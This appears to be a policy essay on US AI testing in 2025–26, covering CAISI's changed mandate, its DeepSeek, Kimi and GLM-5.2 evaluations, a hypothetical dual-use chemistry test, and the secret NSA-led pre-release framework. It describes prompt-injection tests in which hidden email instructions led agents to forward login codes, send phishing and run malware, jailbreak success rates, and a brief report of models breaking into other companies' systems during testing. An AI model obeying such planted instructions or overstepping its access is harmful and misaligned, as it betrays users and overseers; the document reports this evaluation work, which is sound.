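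The most contested order concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Trump gave his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until early September, to update the Pentagon's policy on them, Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the version in force when he gave the order, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. "Appropriate" need not mean that a person approves every strike. The weapons must also pass rigorous hardware and software checks, as well as trials in realistic conditions.

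Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also worried that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident in a hastily fielded system so that an ally would restrict American bases or flights over its territory. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credited the existing rules with keeping such weapons within a set area, letting people stop them, and protecting them against tampering. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons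 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred a narrower revision because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Where NSPM-11 leaves CAISI

The published text gives CAISI no role. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, but not to the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, and it mentions neither the Commerce Department nor NIST. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence were given 120 days to write standard methods for testing national-security AI. The NSA's AI Security Center is also among the bodies that must form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include joint red-teaming, the kind of work CAISI was already doing.

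Trump's orders could still involve CAISI. They cover the whole "national security enterprise", which he defines to include any agency that serves "a national security role", and an official who wanted CAISI to take part could probably argue that it serves one. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which could assign work to CAISI without the public knowing.

CAISI lost no role in testing fielded systems, because Biden had also kept it away from them. It did lose the role he had given it in testing commercial models, including the right to see other agencies' results within 30 days. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed the same month, covers part of that role. CAISI can keep chairing the taskforce by agreement, but NIST's notice still describes TRAINS as carrying out a memorandum that is no longer in force.

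In August 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. If the NSA ends up doing most of the testing, the civilian institute will have a smaller role as an intermediary for American researchers, and the people reading their results will more often work for the Defense Department.

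### One chemistry test, two uses

DualChem, a test for AI models, shows how hard it can be to separate protection from attack. Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, developed it with CAISI and published it in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem's 600 questions cover topics such as designing and making molecules. Older tests mostly consisted of openly harmful requests, but Scale's experts chose questions that an honest chemist and a poisoner might both ask, such as how to synthesise a protein.

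Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models typically got half right, and the best got about two thirds. More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private so that companies cannot train their models on them, which would raise scores without showing real skill.

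A hypothetical example goes a step further than anything Scale or CAISI has announced. Priya, a chemist at CAISI, gives a similar test to an unreleased model whose maker has removed the safeguards. The model answers 400 of 600 questions correctly, and is particularly good at working out how to make a named compound from ingredients that are cheap and easy to buy. She uses the taskforce to send the CDAO the score, the model's best answers and a note on how she obtained them.

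The CDAO passes the file to a laboratory that protects troops against chemical attack. A scientist there notices one answer describes a way to make a nerve agent without any of the ingredients suppliers are supposed to watch for. The government extends the watch list. The laboratory checks whether soldiers' masks and detectors work against the product, and CAISI asks the company to make the public version refuse such requests. Priya's test has done what she hoped and made police officers and commuters safer as well as soldiers.

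The same answer would help someone who wanted to make the nerve agent for use in war. The United States has ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and using chemical weapons but allows research on protection against them. Whether the work is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a small amount of nerve agent to test masks, but nobody may put it in a shell. Inspectors can count shells more easily than they can check what a chemist intends to do with a file, but an official who used the file to develop a weapon would still be breaking the law.

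The model is good at planning chemical reactions, though, and poison is only one application. Suppose someone at a munitions laboratory sees Priya's score and asks the model for a cheaper way to make a high explosive. The convention covers chemicals that harm people through their toxicity, so it does not apply to ordinary explosives. The army may lawfully make them, and the laws of war restrict only how it uses them. If the Pentagon had bought the model, its maker might not be able to object either, because Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Priya's warning about poison would then have become a reason to use the model for ammunition, without anyone breaking a rule.

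American AI policy does little to fill this gap. The nearest thing to a safeguard was in NSM-25, which required agencies planning classified chemical and biological tests to consider how to ensure that nobody "misconstrued" the tests as the development of offensive weapons. That would have helped if, for example, a rival government heard about the tests and suspected a secret weapons programme, but it did not forbid anyone to reuse the results. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum.

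His own memorandum sets no published limit on what a defence agency may do with a test result. If anything, it encourages wider circulation, since it gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to start exchanging AI models and data for shared missions. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 sets no limit either, because it does not apply to systems that are not weapons, such as a chemistry model. The classified annex might contain a limit, but a researcher without a security clearance could not find out before deciding whether to take Priya's job.

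CAISI could give the defense department the score and the missing ingredients, and send the full answers only to people who work on protection. It could also make every member of the taskforce agree to use shared results only to reduce risks. That promise would be hard to enforce once a chemist had read the file, and the Pentagon might respond by running its own tests. But Priya would at least have grounds to refuse if the munitions laboratory asked for her help.

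## The US institute's new mandate and its tests of Chinese models

The US AI Safety Institute began to change direction three months before it changed its name. In March 2025 NIST sent a new research agreement to the institute's consortium, a group of outside organisations that helps it develop ways of measuring AI. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a Wired report, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to offer. It had also removed work on tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content, and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

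NIST rewrote its own standard contract with outsiders; it did not order anyone to delete words from a paper or abandon a project. Some retellings made the change sound like a ban. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, though it also explained that the instruction was part of the updated agreement. Still, a scientist who notices that safety has gone from the list of wanted skills will probably propose something else. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive on ideological bias was beginning to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

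The consortium also dropped "safety" from its name. By March 2026 NIST was calling it the NIST AI Consortium, the name the White House had used in its AI plan the previous summer. In slides from that month, NIST (2026) counted more than 290 member organisations and promised a "re-envisioned" consortium.

### Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that he was turning the institute into CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and gave CAISI six tasks. It was to help write security guidelines and voluntary standards, lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, and compare American AI with that of adversaries. It was also to look for weaknesses and foreign influence in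 adversaries' systems, develop tests with defence, intelligence and other agencies, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the risks listed.

Seven weeks later, the White House gave CAISI more work in its AI Action Plan, which assigned it seventeen tasks, according to NIST. Some continued its existing work, such as testing frontier models for national-security risks and publishing guidelines so that other agencies could run their own tests. CAISI was also to help emergency teams prepare for AI incidents, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and to support a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The programme is close to what many safety researchers want to study,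 but the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead it, according to CSET.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI two tasks that moved it further from its origins. The first was to work with the intelligence agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The second was to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate. On the same page, the plan told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

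| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary standards and guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Joint work with defence and intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of models' ability to act on their own | Yes | Not named |
| Tests for privacy and discrimination | Where appropriate | Not named |
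| Authentication of AI-generated content | Yes | Not named |
| Comparison of American and foreign AI | Not named | Yes |
| Search for backdoors and foreign influence | Not named | Yes |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | Not named | Yes |
| Tests of Chinese models' political content | Not named | Yes |

The government still did some of the work that was dropped from CAISI's list. NIST, for example, had a programme to help forensic examiners detect deepfakes, and planned to release the programme's first set of tools and data in September 2026.

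Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie had a point about the tests, since the same kinds of scientist kept testing whether a model could help someone attack a network or make a poison. Carvao better described the institute's overall purpose. NIST's March 2026 slides listed five areas of focus for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, making the world more receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. A researcher could do useful safety work under the last two,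 but would be doing it for an institute that also promotes American AI.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 because it was capable, apparently cheap to train, and open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. On 30 September, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, some public and some private.

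The best American model scored higher than DeepSeek's models on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 74% of the tasks and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, although DeepSeek's list prices were lower. A model with lower list prices can cost more to use if it needs more attempts to finish a task.

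The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents, where models worked as agents. Testers hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. For instance, an agent asked to summarise a mailbox might open a message with instructions to forward the user's login codes to a stranger. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents based on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords, all inside the simulation.

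CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its training to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These are the most useful figures in the evaluation for anyone choosing a model, including an army, because the weakness would be a problem for any user, such as a hospital that connected R1-0528 to its email, regardless of the user's view of China.

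NIST's headline political finding was that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones. In one set of questions, Ticong reports, DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1 usually did not repeat the narratives in either language, and its difference from the American models was small in English.

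The language of the questions mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that CAISI tested in November. It agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these percentages are not comparable with the September ones.

Independent researchers have found a similar bias in DeepSeek's models, though it may depend on who runs them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how R1 and several other models answered 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers consistently differed from the other models' answers, but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. CAISI ran the models on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's service, so its results may not match what users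 of DeepSeek's app see.

MeriTalk quotes CAISI as warning that it was not asserting any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general" and that its measurements had known limitations. Lutnick left out such qualifications when he announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

His verdict also depended on the choice of American model. For someone who wants to run a model on their own computers, the natural comparison is gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. In the table of scores that CAISI published with its Kimi evaluation, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two cyber ones. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that had produced misinformation and hateful language.

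The results soon became part of a campaign to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the Republican congressman Darin LaHood said he hoped they would win more support for this bipartisan effort. The following June, the think tank CNAS (2026) still wrote in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions. By then DeepSeek had released V4, and CAISI's figure was for a model more than a year old.

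### The second DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI tested V4 Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's new model, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. This time it reported only capability and cost, with no figures for hijacking, jailbreaks or political content. CAISI (2026) gives these scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
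| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
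| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

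V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind. DeepSeek's own data had suggested a gap of about two months, though its technical paper placed the model "3 to 6 months behind" the frontier. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the paper's estimate and suggests that the true gap was larger.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the September result on cost. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

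Brand and Lambert (2026) objected in their newsletter on open models, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, that three benchmarks accounted for most of the gap in capability. CAISI had run only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own benchmark and is not public. CAISI scored the third, ARC-AGI-2, differently from the public leaderboards.

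The table supports them. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI strengthened the effect by weighting the five subjects equally. The hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only benchmark in their subject, so each counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

The gap could still be real. When every model scores above 90% on mathematics tests, those tests can no longer show which model is better, and a real difference will appear only on harder ones. Private tasks also have the advantage that a company cannot have trained its model on them. But outsiders cannot see the questions, so they will find it hard to judge how much of the eight-month gap to believe.

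Brand and Lambert also thought that CAISI's simple set-up, a command line and a fixed budget of text, understated the abilities of models that work better with specialised coding software. This could affect American models as much as Chinese ones. Lambert believes that closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

Other indexes show a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. It compared open models with closed ones, not countries, but most of the leading open models are Chinese. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to an index from the firm Artificial Analysis in which the gap had stayed roughly constant, and added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

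CAISI left political bias out of its V4 report, but V4 still showed it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 fact-based claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model, complied with 96% of harmless requests and 18% of those involving the critical claims. V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims than for harmless requests.

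### Measurement in the middle of a rivalry

Lutnick wanted evidence that American AI was better, and the people who would supply it worked for his department. CAISI also works with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose officials control exports of AI chips to China and have an obvious interest in how far behind China is. A sceptic could reasonably doubt the value of any test made under these conditions.

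One reply is that CAISI has taken precautions it would not need if its aim were propaganda. It says it chose its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests and expose errors in CAISI's results. DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, and as a company selling the model, it has at least as much reason to flatter it as the US government has to disparage it.

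CAISI has also published results that did not suit Lutnick, such as its finding that V4 Pro was good value. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. Testers then used a program that searches for new attacks by varying the most successful ones. GLM-5.2 resisted this program for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

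The rest of the GLM-5.2 report was mixed. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused to build a working attack when acting as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Safety researchers need this kind of detail, and they could not have inferred it from Lutnick's claim of American dominance.

The main objection is to the choice of questions. CAISI tests for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points because the White House told it to, and NIST described the wider task in its recruitment notice as measuring "foreign political bias". The published mandate does not include testing whether American models repeat Washington's talking points. CAISI can measure accurately how often DeepSeek repeats Beijing's line, but a comparison that tests only for that line will always make American models appear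 neutral. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* acknowledges a related weakness: most of its comparison models were Western, and a different selection might have changed the result.

The comparison of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report has a different problem, which is that it compares complete American products with Chinese models alone. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including separate filters that block dangerous requests before or after they reach the model. It tested the Chinese models without such filters, because a user who downloads one would not have them. That is realistic, but someone could add filters to a downloaded model or remove its built-in refusals altogether, as CAISI pointed out.

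On balance, the individual measurements are sound enough to use, particularly those on hijacking and jailbreaks, but the summaries need checking against the tables. The rivalry with China affects which questions CAISI asks more than how it scores the answers. That matters to researchers who hope to work there, because choosing the question is a large part of research. They could also produce every figure in the DeepSeek reports honestly and still have no say over the press release.

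### What American companies agreed to

CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models without permission. For access to the best American models, which their makers keep on their own servers, it depends on agreements with those companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed with a safety institute under Biden, were therefore now working with one whose mandate included American leadership in AI.

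The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, which predate the three newer agreements, companies waive their terms of service, which would otherwise forbid CAISI's staff from jailbreaking a model or probing it for weaknesses. Both sides also share results confidentially to improve safeguards and testing methods.

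The GLM-5.2 report gives an example of access with reduced safeguards. CAISI tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their separate filters, to measure the most the models could do. The models were still trained to refuse harmful requests, so the scores might underestimate their abilities. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the possible results, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

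The results can also reach people outside the companies' safety teams. According to the slides, one goal of the TRAINS taskforce is to distribute findings to national-security partners "for use in their mission space". That wording does not limit the Pentagon to using a finding as a warning. NIST does not say in the slides whether a company can object to a particular use.

If a company withdrew from this voluntary arrangement, CAISI could still buy access to its public models, but it would lose access to unreleased models and versions without filters, along with permission to attack them. The agreements also make it easier for CAISI to be candid about Chinese companies than about American ones. CAISI needed nothing from DeepSeek and published the failures of the company's models in detail, but it owes Anthropic and OpenAI confidentiality and wants to see their next models. NIST later removed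 its web page about the agreements.

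## The 2026 executive order and the halt to public test reports

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department put up a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Courtney Rozen of Reuters found that by the afternoon of 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website. Three weeks afterwards President Trump gave the NSA the deciding role in judging how dangerous a model is as a hacking tool. A week after that, the press reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

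### Why Mythos prompted the order

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos turned out to be good at hacking, though Anthropic had not planned this. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, models of this kind can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than anyone can repair them. A flaw is most dangerous between the day an attacker learns of it and the day users install the repair. A hospital that needs three weeks to update its records system can handle one new flaw a month but not fifty in a day.

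Anthropic delayed the public release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations working on cyber defence, so that they could find and fix flaws before criminals and foreign states found them. Mondaq, which carries law firms' notes to clients, names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that changed the administration's mind. Until then, Trump had resisted almost anything that might slow AI companies.

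Trump was still reluctant. In May he rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. That draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, while the version he signed on 2 June allows 30. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier draft, said companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

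The order's procedure is close to the one Anthropic had devised for itself, in which trusted defenders get a model before everyone else. Trump added two steps at the beginning. The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to need this procedure, and the government may see them before the defenders do.

### What the order provides

The third section of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers the testing of frontier models. Trump gave three officials 60 days to set up the testing system: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

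Their first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump did not define the threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's cybersecurity adviser), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that this leaves the final decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

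Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. A company whose model solves 63 cannot see the tasks, so it cannot object that five of them were faulty. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a developer can refuse to take part but "can't decline the label".

Even the developer may not learn how its model scored, because officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence in the order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, and the grammar allows two readings. Ropes & Gray took the phrase to mean the decision on whether a model is covered, while Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took it to mean the decision on when to share an assessment.

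The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the companies. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government has access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. The public launch may come much later, although Fortune (2026) described the period as a review before launch. For example, a company could give officials a model on 1 March, release it to banks and power companies on 31 March, and put it on sale in May.

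Trump also ruled out reading the section as requiring a licence or clearance before a model's release. A company can therefore keep its model private until release, regardless of the NSA's view.

Commerce has only a consultative role. The three officials must consult its secretary, through the director of NIST, on both the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director need not consult him on whether a particular model is covered. The order does not name CAISI, whereas under Biden's memorandum the civilian institute led the unclassified cyber tests. CAISI's staff have more experience testing commercial models than almost anyone else in government, so they will probably be asked for help, but the order does not require anyone to consult them about a designation.

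The new process covers only hacking. It doesn't include tests for biological and chemical dangers or for what a model does when nobody is supervising it, so the order took none of that work away from CAISI.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service says the system might miss a dangerous model if a big developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that hackers and spies will want to break into any federal system that collects sensitive details about the best models. It also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency about the tests. CAISI had published its reports without a contract requiring it to, which made them easy to stop.

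### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts the story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They gave the instruction amid worry that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

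Agencies were also competing for control of the work. Some officials thought the order gave a new group of agencies the work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal called it a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. OpenAI had asked the government to strengthen CAISI the week before. When the Journal asked the White House for comment, a spokeswoman said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the instruction. The evidence for the halt therefore comes from anonymous sources, and the exact terms of the halt are uncertain.

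Senator Ted Budd objected to the reported halt in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and the private organisations that test models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He sent a copy to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd.

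His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which had let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The example was shrewd, partly because it appeals to Republicans. It also exposed a problem with the instruction, which, as the Journal reported it, did not distinguish between Mythos and DeepSeek's models. Concern about Mythos is a reason to say little about that model, but a poor reason to withhold all security findings on models that anyone can download and test.

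### A framework that few people may read

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official said they had finished the details of the cyber tests, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, the public had learned from Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

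On 4 August officials discussed the framework privately with industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that the White House did not intend to publish it, although Trump had required secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Axios also asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Britain, whose AISI would be an obvious candidate, did not answer.

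Accounts differ on how much the largest companies already knew. Fortune, citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits. Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that the same three firms had not seen the details before the meeting. Both accounts can be true if the final text differed from the draft. Either way, a small developer that nobody briefed would have to decide whether to join the scheme without reading its rules.

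Critics with different politics objected. Fortune reported that five Democratic senators had pressed for details. A letter that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released on 4 August warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions would make Chinese models look more predictable than American ones. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any outcome. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

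Those developers' models are outside the tests too. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House excluded open-weight models from the voluntary testing, while Cairncross promoted American ones abroad. This is hard to reconcile with the security case for the order. If a company finds that a model on its own servers is too helpful to hackers, it can restrict it the same day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. DiMolfetta reported in late August that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part.

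On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group wants rigorous testing of frontier models but does not trust an administration that has already retaliated against an AI company to decide in private whose products may reach customers. The group's objection overstates the government's formal power, since the order forbids licensing. But its suspicion of informal pressure is reasonable, because a company that sells to the government has good reason to keep it happy.

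The suit has produced very little readable text. In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, as screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

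The government had to list the records it refused to release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dates from 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were apparently running some version of the process before they had written down its rules.

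The government gave several grounds for withholding the framework, including the privacy of presidential communications and a claim that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." It said it could not separate out any part of the framework for release. It also said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

### What has come out since June

CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, continued to release other information publicly. In July, NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In early November, NIST (2026) published the findings of a workshop on managing AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions.

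On 24 November CAISI, by then under its newest name, asked for comments by 22 February on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.) Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A tester who gets a poison recipe from a model needs to know how much uplift it provides. If a student with a chemistry textbook gets as far as one with a chatbot, the chatbot has not added much danger. A sound method for measuring this would be useful to any laboratory in the world.

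DualChem, the chemistry test from October, comes closest to a published result. Scale released the test, which came out of a research agreement that the company and the institute had announced in February 2025, long before the halt. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily build more such tests in other fields, but could not share details of its other work with CAISI. He also said that analysing the results and making policy is up to the government. The published scores do not show what CAISI has found in unreleased models.

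That summer, AISI published some of CAISI's findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a joint assessment. This does not prove that the White House had lifted its instruction, since AISI is a British body.

None of these publications is a report devoted to an American frontier model. CAISI researchers can apparently still publish on testing methods, and may be able to release findings about a Chinese model through a partner. If they discover something alarming in the next model from OpenAI or Google, they can tell the company and other officials, but nothing in the public record since June suggests that they could tell anyone else.

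### Which results need to stay secret

The case for secrecy is strong where a result would help someone attack. Attackers could follow a report that explains how a model broke into a particular brand of router until the routers' owners had installed a patch. The NSA is also well equipped for this work, because its staff know how real attackers operate, can build tests around flaws that nobody else has found, and have secure buildings to keep those tests in. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them, which is why Scale keeps DualChem's private.

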